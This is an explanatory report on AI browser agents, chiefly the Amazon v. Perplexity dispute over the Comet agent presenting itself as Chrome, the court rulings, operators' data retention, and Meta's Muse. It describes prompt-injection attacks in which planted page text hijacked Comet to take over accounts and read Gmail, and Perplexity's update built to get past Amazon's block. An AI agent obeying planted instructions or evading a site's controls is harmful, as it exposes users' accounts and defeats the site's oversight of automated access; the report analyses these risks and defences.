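OpenAI, by contrast, began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and they may appear on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads partly from the current conversation, even if the user has turned personalisation off. If personalisation is on, the system also uses past chats and memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they can't influence ChatGPT's answers.

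For now, users who see ads can't use the cloud browser, because OpenAI doesn't offer it on the Free or Go plan. But a subscriber who later moves down to Go might keep old chats about things the agent shopped for, and OpenAI lists past chats among the signals it uses to choose ads.

One benefit of a hidden agent is that it gets the shopper past the shop's sponsored products. But if the agent's operator sells ads of its own, the shopper may become more valuable to that business, because they have told the operator what they want in their own words. That is often more than the shop would have learned from a few clicks.

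### Whether the reasons fit the defaults

Safety is a good reason to keep some records. If hidden text on a page hijacks an agent, or a user sends one to attack a website, the operator needs to find out what happened. Anthropic says it keeps computer-use screenshots to help enforce its usage policy, and by default it deletes them within 30 days. OpenAI keeps temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety.

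If a month is enough in those cases, safety doesn't explain why OpenAI keeps a screenshot from ChatGPT agent until the user deletes it. Some investigations will take longer than a month, but an operator could keep the records needed for them and delete the rest.

A better explanation for the long retention periods is that people like to keep their history. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* describes the same rule for ordinary chats, which stay in the account until the user or the workspace's policy removes them, and most people would be annoyed to lose a conversation after 30 days. A screenshot can also serve as evidence if the agent orders 24 rolls instead of 12. These are reasons to let users keep screenshots, but deleting them after a month unless the user saved them would serve the same purpose.

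An AI browser can remember a user's interests without keeping the pages they visit. When an Atlas user turned on browser memories, OpenAI summarised the pages on its servers, deleted their contents right afterwards, and deleted the summaries within seven days. It kept only the resulting facts, such as the user's interest in vegetarian recipes. The feature was optional. An AI assistant in Firefox that learns how a person uses the web is also entirely opt-in, according to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*.

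Debugging doesn't seem to require page contents either. Atlas sent diagnostic logs by default, but according to OpenAI, these contained technical details and publicly known addresses. Operators won't be able to reproduce some faults without the page that caused them, but they could ask the user to send it.

The defaults on training are the hardest to defend as a service to the user. Business customers get an agent that does the same work without training on their visits, so the task can't depend on it. Training on real visits probably improves later agents, which benefits every user a little, but the operator gains much more. By the operator's default, people who never open the settings contribute their pages. OpenAI's separate setting for pages browsed in Atlas was off until the user turned it on, which is evidence that an operator can ask first.

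These terms apply whether or not the agent identifies itself to the website. OpenAI kept screenshots from ChatGPT agent, which identified itself, and Perplexity received page contents from Comet, which didn't. If someone reads the news through a disguised agent, the operator may still store their question and parts of the article under their account.

Users who want to limit what the operator sees need software that sends the operator less data. Atlas let people with recent Macs summarise pages for browser memories on the device, so the contents didn't go to OpenAI's servers for that purpose. On 1 September 2026 Perplexity switched on Hybrid Compute in its Mac app. Gear Live's *Perplexity's New Mac Feature* (2026) explains that when a task involves something private, a small model on the user's computer is supposed to handle that step. Either method would work just as well in an agent that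 identified itself accurately to every website.

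## Comet in Amazon's store: an AI browser that presented itself as Chrome

Comet didn't identify itself accurately to Amazon. The lawsuit that followed produced an unusually detailed record of how a disguised agent works and why its operator wanted the disguise. Much of that record is what each company told a court about the other, so parts of it remain disputed.

### From "Buy with Pro" to the lawsuit

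In November 2024, before it had a browser, Perplexity offered paying subscribers a feature called "Buy with Pro", which bought products from Amazon for them. According to Kaba, Perplexity placed the orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed, including some with Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Kaba's letter says this broke Prime's terms and risked making returns difficult for customers. Retail Dive reports that Amazon's lawsuit also accuses Perplexity of misappropriating Prime benefits.

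"Buy with Pro" probably hid more about the shopper from Amazon than Comet does, because the account and its purchase history belonged to Perplexity, while Comet's users shop from their own accounts. Amazon would still have needed a delivery address for "Buy with Pro" orders.

Amazon complained on 19 November 2024 and says Perplexity then agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. According to PPC Land's report on Amazon's court complaint, Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, and on 4 August Amazon told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents had to identify themselves and that Comet's agent was not allowed in the store. Amazon says Shevelenko answered that Comet wasn't "agentic", which contradicted Perplexity's own marketing.

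On 19 August Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that, according to Amazon, was designed to get past the barrier and did. Amazon raised the matter with Srinivas twice in September and says he didn't deny that the agent was shopping without identifying itself. On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free for everyone.

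Kaba's letter followed on Friday, 31 October, and gave Perplexity until Monday afternoon to comply. Amazon sued on Tuesday, 4 November, and Perplexity published its reply, "Bullying is not innovation", the same day. A federal judge barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order later that month and lifted it in August.

### What Comet sends to Perplexity

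In a Ninth Circuit brief reported by PPC Land (2026), Perplexity described how Comet communicates with the company's servers. The Assistant is off until the user clicks a tab in the corner of the window. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, it may send Perplexity an encrypted screenshot or a copy of the page's HTML code. Perplexity says it uses this material only to carry out the task and, when necessary, to find software errors, and that it automatically deletes everything within 30 days.

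The Assistant can't log in to Amazon until the user types the password, and it needs further manual approval before it buys anything. These requirements limit what Perplexity can do with an account, but the encryption protects the screenshot only on its way to Perplexity, which has to decrypt it to use it.

Perplexity compares its view of the page to looking over the user's shoulder, and says the Assistant never sends more than the user can see in the window. That may be too strong, because a page's code commonly includes text that the browser doesn't display, and an HTML snapshot would include that text unless Comet strips it out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose brief supports Perplexity, also says the Assistant may send browsing history that might be relevant to the task, which isn't on the screen.

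According to the same brief, no part of Comet accesses past purchases or full card numbers unless they appear on a page that the user has opened or told the Assistant to open. Those pages may still reveal a lot about the user, because a shopper who asks for the same paper towels as last time is asking the Assistant to open the order history.

Amazon and Perplexity largely agree about the route the data takes but disagree about who is acting. Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's computers make no direct requests to Amazon's. But Amazon argued in a court filing, summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the data, even if it works through the user's computer. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address or card number,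 according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The comparison is weak because autofill only inserts saved details and never decides which page to open next.

### Why Comet kept Chrome's name

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, defends Comet's user-agent string as part of the old custom of imitating Chrome so that pages work. Perplexity makes the same argument in its brief, citing Edge, Brave and Opera, but only Brave is a fair example because Edge and Opera add their own tags. Amazon overstates the contrast with Comet when it says that other browsers with agents use distinctive strings, since Staufer and colleagues found that few agents publish a stable one.

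Compatibility explains well enough why Comet had the string it did at launch, but not why Perplexity kept that string after 4 August, when Amazon had asked for a different one. Perplexity could have added a tag, as Microsoft does with Edge, and kept the rest unchanged so that pages still worked.

Perplexity's real objection, made elsewhere in the brief, is that Amazon wanted a distinctive string so it could block the Assistant and force customers to look at advertisements, and that no law requires a browser to send any particular string. From August 2025, then, Perplexity disguised Comet mainly to keep Amazon from blocking the Assistant.

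### What the shopper gets out of it

Shoppers benefit substantially from an agent. Rescorla points out that executives have long had assistants for tedious errands, while most people can't afford one. An agent that costs $100 a month, or nothing, makes that help affordable for many more people.

An independent agent can also look beyond one shop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation notes that Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, only gives information about products sold on Amazon. Comet can check whether the paper towels are cheaper somewhere else. The brief cites an estimate that curbs on airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year by letting airlines such as Southwest raise prices, sometimes by more than 20%. It also cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many of its customers. Nobody has made a similar estimate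 for AI agents, and the savings on paper towels would be small, but shoppers get a worse comparison when it leaves out the world's largest retailer.

Perplexity based its case on these benefits in "Bullying is not innovation". The company argued that Amazon ought to love an easier way to shop because it means more sales, but that Amazon cares more about ads, upsells and "confusing offers" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity also wrote in the post that an agent should be private, personal and powerful, but under "private" it repeated its argument against discrimination, which concerns access more than privacy.

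The "personal" part is more persuasive. Perplexity says the agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". On this view Comet is like a personal shopper, and a customer who sends someone else to the store doesn't normally have to tell the store first. Even the judge who ruled against Perplexity in March had some sympathy for the idea, saying at the hearing that people "ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in".

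Amazon prefers to compare Comet to a food-delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison fitted "Buy with Pro" well, because Perplexity held the account and stood between the customer and the shop. It fits Comet less well, since the customer has the account, the order and the right to return it. But Comet isn't quite a personal shopper either, because a hired shopper, unlike Comet, doesn't usually ask another company what to do at every step or send it images that it may keep for a month.

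### Whether Amazon would have let a declared Comet in

The disguise's value to the shopper depends on what Amazon would have done without it. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that Kaba's letter left open the possibility of Comet operating in Amazon's store if it did so transparently. The letter supports that reading, since it demands that Perplexity stop operating covertly and says that Amazon welcomes discussions with AI companies.

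Other evidence suggests that Amazon would very probably have turned away a Comet that identified itself, at least until Perplexity made a deal. The letter also requires Perplexity to respect whatever Amazon decides about agents in its store, and Amazon said publicly that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. According to SCC Online, a legal news site, Amazon said that an identifying string would allow it to block the Assistant. The court order Amazon requested, as quoted by PPC Land, would have covered any access "using AI agents", with no exception for agents that identify themselves.

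So the disguise got shoppers something they would otherwise have lost, but it also put them in an awkward position. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. According to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that these conditions bind its customers and not Perplexity, but only Perplexity decides what name Comet sends.

### What Perplexity gets out of it

The disguise protects Perplexity's product. The company bought a browser maker, Sidekick, and put nearly 100 people to work on Comet, its largest team for any project. Many browsers are free, and the Assistant sets Comet apart from them. Perplexity told the appeals court that exclusion from Amazon would cripple the browser in its most important use, and that users who left for a competitor would be unlikely to come back. It had earlier asked the district court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond against such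 losses. The judge required no bond because he found too little information to support any figure.

A shopper whose agent can't use Amazon has to spend a few minutes placing the order by hand. Perplexity loses that access for all of its users at once, so any one shop's decision matters much more to Perplexity than to any one user.

The disguise also let Perplexity operate in Amazon's store without Amazon's consent. Amazon says Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to wait for terms, which might have included a fee. The terms might also have been bad for shoppers, if Amazon had required Comet to show its sponsored products. Perplexity and the shopper both want Comet to rank products without interference from Amazon, but only Perplexity gains from avoiding a fee, unless it passes the saving on.

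Comet also gives Perplexity access to purchase data. Amazon knows what its customers look at and buy on Amazon, while Perplexity can follow the same person through several shops and see which offers they rejected as well as which one they chose. Perplexity says in its brief that it uses the screenshots only for the task and for fixing errors, which would rule out advertising. The disguise lets the visits continue, though it doesn't increase what Perplexity receives from any one of them.

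### Amazon's reasons and its advertising business

Amazon gives two main reasons for wanting to recognise agents: security and the quality of the shopping experience. On the second, Kaba argues that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method and may leave out important product information. Those are reasonable worries about any agent, but Perplexity says in its brief that Amazon produced no evidence that any customer had complained about the Assistant or had trouble with it. The lack of complaints leaves Amazon's claim without much support, though it doesn't show that Comet shopped well, because Comet was still new and a shopper who got a poor deal might never have found out.

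Rescorla replies to Amazon that people who download Comet and use it to shop there have deliberately chosen Comet's version of the store over Amazon's. Some of what Amazon calls its curated experience also consists of products that sellers have paid to promote.

Those payments are very large. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68.6 billion for 2025, up from the $56 billion that Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon's legal threats* (2025) gives for the year before. Jeff Green, who runs the rival advertising company The Trade Desk, estimated that roughly 90% of that revenue comes from sponsored listings, which an agent can ignore. In its complaint, Amazon put its losses from Comet at "well in excess of $260,000", about what its advertising brought in every two minutes in 2025. Amazon probably did not go to court over the money it had already lost, but it could lose a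 good part of its advertising revenue if agents became a common way to shop.

Amazon doesn't object to AI shopping in general. More than 300 million people used its AI shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2025, and Amazon credits it with nearly $12 billion a year in additional sales. In March 2026 Amazon began charging advertisers for clicks on prompts in its own AI shopping conversations. Its Buy for Me agent shops on other retailers' sites. PPC Land contrasts Amazon with Walmart, which welcomes outside agents. Walmart's advertising business brings in nearly $6.4 billion a year, less than a tenth as much as Amazon's, so Walmart has less advertising revenue to lose by letting them in.

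Semafor calls advertising the simple reason for Amazon's stance. Amazon denies this, according to FindLaw, and says it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience". Advertising seems the better explanation for Amazon's request that Perplexity remove Amazon from Comet completely. A company concerned only with security or service could have set conditions for letting the agent in. Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon offered Comet any conditions beyond identifying itself and accepting Amazon's decision.

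One of Amazon's complaints about advertising deserves more sympathy. Advertisers pay Amazon to show their products to people, so when an agent loads a page with ads, Amazon has to filter out that view before billing them. Disguising the agent makes this harder, and if Amazon misses a visit, a seller pays for an ad that nobody saw. That seller is neither the user nor the operator and had no part in the decision to hide the agent. Labeling agents would solve this problem even if Amazon let them all in.

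### Would identification make shoppers safer?

Amazon's security argument rests mostly on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish one from the other. The planted text can be invisible to people. An attacker can even hide it in a picture, where it looks like noise.

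Tests showed that the danger to Comet's users was real. In 2025 researchers at Brave demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and the attacker gained control of the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail. In another test, which Kaba's letter cites, Comet opened an obvious phishing message, visited the malicious site and asked the user for their bank login. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026) mentions an analysis that found Comet up to 85% more vulnerable to phishing and web attacks than Chrome. Perplexity may have fixed these flaws since, but nobody has found a complete defence against this kind of attack.

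On Amazon, a hijacked agent could order goods for the attacker or post fake reviews. Perplexity requires the user to approve each purchase, which should prevent some of this if people read what they are approving. The approval step wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from revealing the user's address or order history.

Rescorla is not convinced that this explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious flaws, criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over weak security. That is a fair point about Amazon's motives, but it slightly understates how prompt injection differs from ordinary flaws. A browser maker can usually fix an ordinary flaw once someone reports it, but prompt injection is harder to fix because it exploits how the model reads.

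Whether a label would help depends on where the planted instructions are. If they are on another site, as in Brave's demonstration, the best defence is for the browser to keep what it reads on one site from affecting what it does on another. Only Perplexity can build that into Comet, and telling Amazon about the agent wouldn't help it do so. If a seller has hidden the instructions in a product photo on Amazon, Amazon can scan its listings for them without knowing which visitors are agents, although research on detecting such instructions has not been encouraging so far.

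A label would be more useful for limiting the damage. If Amazon knew an agent was using an account, it could ask for the password again before accepting a new delivery address, or limit how much the agent could spend. It could block a version of Comet with a known flaw until Perplexity fixed it. After an attack, it could work out which orders to cancel. A bank might want similar controls.

Amazon identified Comet even though it carried no label. According to the complaint, Amazon's engineers spent significant time on a forensic analysis that distinguished Comet's fingerprint from ordinary customers' traffic. Kaba says that Amazon had to repeat the analysis after Perplexity's update. Disguise therefore makes these safeguards slower and less reliable, though not impossible, and the shopper's account is exposed during the delay.

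Removing Comet from Amazon would end the risk there, but it would not protect the same user's email or bank account, where the researchers' demonstrations were the most alarming. It would also take the agent away from people who had accepted the risk. The security argument is a good reason to tell Amazon that an agent is present, but it gives weaker support to Amazon's demand for the right to refuse every agent, however well secured.

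A label also creates a security risk if Comet shows it to every site. A hostile site could show its planted instructions only to agents and give people a clean page, which would make the attack harder to discover. Perplexity could reduce that risk by having Comet identify the agent only on sites where the user has chosen to log in. Amazon would then know about the agent before checkout, but Comet would not reveal it to an unfamiliar site when the user only wanted a page summarised.

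## The court ruling that the user, not the operator, visits the site

Amazon sued Perplexity under an anti-hacking law, so the courts had to decide whether the shopper or Perplexity enters Amazon's computers when Comet buys something. The shopper has an account and is allowed in, but Amazon had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to keep its agent out. The entry was therefore unauthorized only if Perplexity, rather than the shopper, is the visitor.

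The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986, when few people had reason to use a stranger's computer. Congress wanted to stop break-ins. McSherry and colleagues cite an example from a Senate report of that year, in which teenagers got into the radiation treatment records of 6,000 cancer patients. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) lists the five things Amazon had to show: that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation, obtained information, obtained it from a "protected" computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same wording, so a court's interpretation in a dispute between two companies also affects what counts as a crime.

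### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser's agent out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered those accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way.

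The idea that a user's permission isn't enough to give an outside company access to a platform comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts on one page, and it used their Facebook data, with their consent, to send promotional messages. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the resulting rule is that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have handed over their passwords, and the company breaks the law if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter.

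Chesney applied the rule with some reluctance, saying at the hearing that she was "kind of stuck" with a statute so broad that it "covers people who may be performing a beneficial act". Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused her order on 17 March, before it took effect.

Perplexity argued that *Power Ventures* involved other people's private information, while Comet's agent sees only information belonging to the shopper using it. In their brief for EFF and Mozilla, McSherry and colleagues preferred a later case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that nobody needs authorisation to open a public page. Most of Amazon's product pages are public, so that ruling would protect an agent that compares products, but it would do much less for one that buys them, because the checkout is behind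 a password.

### Who acts when the Assistant clicks

At the appeal hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops". The lawyer said that a user who was really the one shopping could carry on without Perplexity.

In Educated Guesswork, Rescorla calls the agent's dependence on Perplexity's servers an accident of how Perplexity built the product, since an agent with its model on the user's own device would keep working without them. The purchase would also stop if the shopper's internet provider went down, and that wouldn't make the provider the buyer. Unlike an internet provider, though, Perplexity's servers choose what to click. So Amazon had a point about Perplexity's part in the visit, but the fact that cutting the connection stops the purchase is poor evidence for it.

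Amazon also wrote that Perplexity could no more deny accessing Amazon's site than someone who sends a mail bomb could blame the postman. Perplexity answered that this treats users as delivery workers, when they are the ones who activate the Assistant and tell it what to do. This is a good answer for the paper towels, which the shopper asked for, but it would be weaker if the agent did something on Amazon that the shopper hadn't requested.

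"Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," said Judge Eric Tung, one of the three appeal judges, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared itself to Apple, which doesn't visit Amazon when someone opens the store in Safari. But Apple's servers, unlike Perplexity's, don't choose the next page. Tung suggested a comparison closer to Amazon's view, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

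Outside groups were more worried about how a win for Amazon would affect other software. McSherry and colleagues warned that websites could use such a ruling to forbid password managers and screen readers. They noted that in 2020 Facebook had threatened the makers of Friendly, a small browser, under anti-hacking laws because the browser changed how Facebook looked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief. According to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, the two groups feared that Amazon's interpretation of the law would discourage journalism and research that rely on automated tools. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* adds that people could face liability for using common browser extensions. These are strong reasons to interpret the law narrowly, but they would apply even if Perplexity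 did control Comet's visits.

### The August decision

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion started from the word "access", which the Supreme Court had defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describe the rest of his reasoning.

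The court first found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The judges relied on the description of Comet in the EFF and Mozilla brief, which they said "articulates the nature of the system most clearly", according to EFF.

The court ruled that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took that to mean a person or a company, which excludes the Assistant, "however advanced". That left the possibility that Perplexity entered by using the Assistant as its tool. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, but the court said those activities don't "by themselves" amount to entering.

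Perplexity's servers partly steer its agent, and the court didn't explain how much steering would make Perplexity itself a visitor to the site. This is the least developed part of the court's reasoning. Someone who steers a robot through the front door of a house has arguably entered it, unlike someone who gives a burglar directions over the phone.

*Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that *Power Ventures* didn't prevent this ruling because the judges in that case had focused on permission and assumed that the company had gained access. The court also considered a 2022 case in which a lower court had found that BrandTotal's browser extension wasn't gaining access when it collected data Meta had already sent to users. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data, but in both cases, neither company's own servers visited the site.

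The court supported this conclusion with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were accessing the site illegally, its customers might be criminally liable for helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

Amazon also relied on California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly and covers a person who causes it. The court again concluded that the user accesses the store or causes the access. This is harder to accept than the federal holding, because a company whose servers choose each click can fairly be said to cause the access.

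Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to persuade the judges. They thought shoppers who got a worse experience through Comet would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges added that an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote, in a passage that McCarthy quotes. Its holding covers only the meaning of "access" in this law, for this product, on the evidence so far. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the court decided only that Amazon would probably lose on this point, and sent the case back to Chesney.

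The fact that Comet identified itself as Chrome barely affected the result. Amazon's original complaint alleged that Perplexity had entered with intent to defraud by sending requests that passed for a customer's own, but that claim also requires Perplexity to have accessed Amazon's computers. If the user is the visitor, the name the browser gives matters little under the CFAA.

### From a local model to a relay

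The court's test works well for Comet as the judges understood it. Rescorla describes other arrangements in which the user's browser still makes every request but the user is less and less involved in the visit. The table compares three of them with a cloud-run agent.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the site | Who asked for the visit | If the operator's servers go down |
|---|---|---|---|
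| Model on the user's own device | The user's | The user | The agent keeps working |
| Model on the operator's servers, as in Comet | The user's | The user | The agent stops |
| Operator sends its own commands through the user's browser | The user's | The operator | The visits stop |
| Cloud-run agent | The operator's | The user | The agent stops |

In the third arrangement, the operator uses the browser as a relay. This is technically easy, because a model controls a browser by producing text that the browser's software turns into clicks and page requests, and an operator could write that text instead. The browser would then visit the site from the user's home, logged in as the user, for a purpose the user doesn't know about. Rescorla thinks most technologists would call the operator the visitor in this case. He doesn't accuse Perplexity of doing this, though some scraping systems and criminal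 networks route traffic through other people's home connections.

Neither side's test separates Comet from the relay. The court's first question has the same answer for both, because the user's computer contacts the site in each case. Amazon's point about severing the connection also applies to both, because each stops if the operator's servers fail. The important difference is whether the visit serves a request the user made, but this can be hard to apply even to a single task. If a shopper asks for paper towels and the agent also opens fifty pages of kitchen goods because the operator wants their prices, only the first part of the visit serves the shopper's request.

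A shop couldn't tell from the traffic why the agent requested the extra pages, and a truthful label wouldn't show this either, because it identifies only the software. To find out, someone would have to compare the user's instructions with the operator's commands, most of which only the operator has.

In McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman comments on the ruling and says he expects courts to examine this kind of detail. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also passed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. He suspects that an operator becomes the legal actor once it gives its users enough help, though nobody yet knows how much that is.

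A cloud-run agent fails the court's first test because the operator's own computer requests the page. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Oddly, ChatGPT agent, which declares itself, gets less protection from this ruling than Comet, which presented itself as Chrome. An operator worried about the CFAA has a reason to move its agent onto users' devices, but the ruling gives it no reason to be honest with websites about the agent.

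### Amazon turns to its contracts

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the judges had ignored precedent and the lower court's findings of fact, and had weakened site owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

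Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This remains an allegation. It could matter a great deal if it concerns the route the data takes, because the first step of the ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's. Evidence that they did would reopen the question of who visited the site. An error about something else, such as how long Perplexity keeps screenshots, might damage Perplexity's credibility without changing the answer.

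Constantin also reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had left contract claims open, and a website can win on them after losing under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won its CFAA appeal in 2022, but later that year the district court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

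Amazon may find it harder to repeat that against Perplexity, which says it isn't a party to the Conditions of Use. Amazon could instead claim tortious interference, which means wrongly causing someone else to break a contract. Wilson Sonsini lists this among the claims the court didn't address, along with trespass to chattels (interfering with another person's property, here Amazon's servers) and a claim under the federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works.

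The disguise could matter much more in an interference case than it did under the CFAA. A shopper who uses the Assistant as it comes breaks Amazon's identification rule because of a choice Perplexity made after Amazon told it about the rule. Perplexity could answer that shoppers choose Comet freely and that Amazon's rule is unreasonable.

### The risk to the shopper

The judges didn't want people to become criminals for using an AI browser. But by ruling that the user is the one who visits the site, they also made the user the obvious person to hold responsible. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users.

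A CFAA claim against a shopper would probably be weak. Shoppers have permission to use their own accounts, and IAPP argues, based on *Van Buren*, that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA. The claim would be stronger against a shopper who got past a technical block after a clear warning, because that would look more like unauthorized access.

The contract is a more realistic problem. IAPP points out that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", which describes a Comet user. In September 2026 Amazon began telling people who sent Meta's agent, Muse, to its store that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

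Amazon is unlikely to sue many shoppers for having an agent buy paper towels, because each case would cost far more than it could recover and shops don't want to sue their own customers. Closing or restricting an account is much cheaper. The shopper could then lose their order history and a convenient way to return things, while Perplexity would lose one customer's use of its agent on Amazon.

Perplexity's terms give that shopper little protection. According to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Terms of Service*, a summary written by a language model, a consumer can recover no more than $100 or what they paid in the last six months, and must use private arbitration instead of going to court. Six months of the $20 plan costs $120. Even if Perplexity promised to cover customers' losses, that cap would make the promise worth very little to someone facing a legal claim. Perplexity reorganised these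 terms shortly before the ruling, but ConductAtlas (2026) found no material change to the parties' core rights.

Rescorla would accept part of this outcome. He objects to holding a browser's maker responsible when a user breaks a site's terms, because the user decides which browser to install, how to set it up and where to go. That principle is sound for an ad blocker, which someone installs to block ads. It fits Comet less well, because the missing label breaks Amazon's rule, and the shopper has probably never heard of a User-Agent string.

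## Meta's Muse and Amazon's rules for outside agents

Perplexity won its appeal largely because Comet's browser runs on the shopper's own computer. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September 2026, runs in Meta's cloud. It visits shops from Meta's computers, so the ruling on Comet protects it less. Amazon blocked Muse twelve days after the launch.

### A browser in Meta's cloud

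Each user of Muse gets a virtual machine, a computer simulated on Meta's servers, with its own browser. The user can watch the browser at work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. Someone could ask it over WhatsApp to find cheap paper towels, then forget about the request until the agent asks for permission to buy them.

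Muse needs the shopper's password to log in to a shop, but Meta says the agent "has no visibility into" passwords or payment methods. These go into secure storage, including any password the user types into the cloud browser, and Muse can use them from there. SiliconANGLE reports that the software around the model runs in an isolated cell without the real credentials, so some other part of the system has to enter the password. This is a good defence against prompt injection because a hijacked agent can't reveal a password it has never seen, although it could still misuse an account it had already logged in to.

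Meta's wording refers to the agent, though, and a hurried reader could think it refers to the company. The passwords are still on a computer that Meta runs.

A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine and checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. If no existing policy authorises an action, Sentinel asks the user. Users can limit a permission to a single transaction, or let Muse read their email but not send it. Muse also asks them before it buys something. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving without thinking, so Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before. These controls protect users from actions they haven't authorised, but as Meta describes it, Sentinel doesn't check whether the shop allows agents.

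Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a card number for a single purchase, so the shop never gets the real one. This gives the shopper some privacy from the shop, and it would work just as well if Muse identified itself. The single-use number would hide less on Amazon, where a regular customer usually has a card on file.

The operator controls much more of the visit with Muse than with Comet. The browser, the password, the shop's cookie and whatever Muse remembers about the user are on Meta's computers instead of the user's device. Muse also keeps working after the user closes their laptop, while Comet stops. Outsiders can record little of a cloud visit. Meta partly makes up for this by giving users an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do, but Meta's own system writes that trail.

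### What Meta promises about the data

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its most important promise is that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with Meta's ad systems. This is a change from October 2025, when Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI products to choose the ads and posts they see. Under that policy, someone who chatted with Meta's assistant about hiking might later see ads for boots, but asking Muse to buy boots shouldn't have that effect.

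The promise doesn't cover purchase data that shops send to Meta, and Meta doesn't mention this in its announcement. Many shops use a tracking tool that reports purchases to Meta so they can see whether their Facebook ads worked. If Muse buys the boots from one of those shops, Meta's ad systems could receive a record of the purchase from the shop, even if Muse shares nothing.

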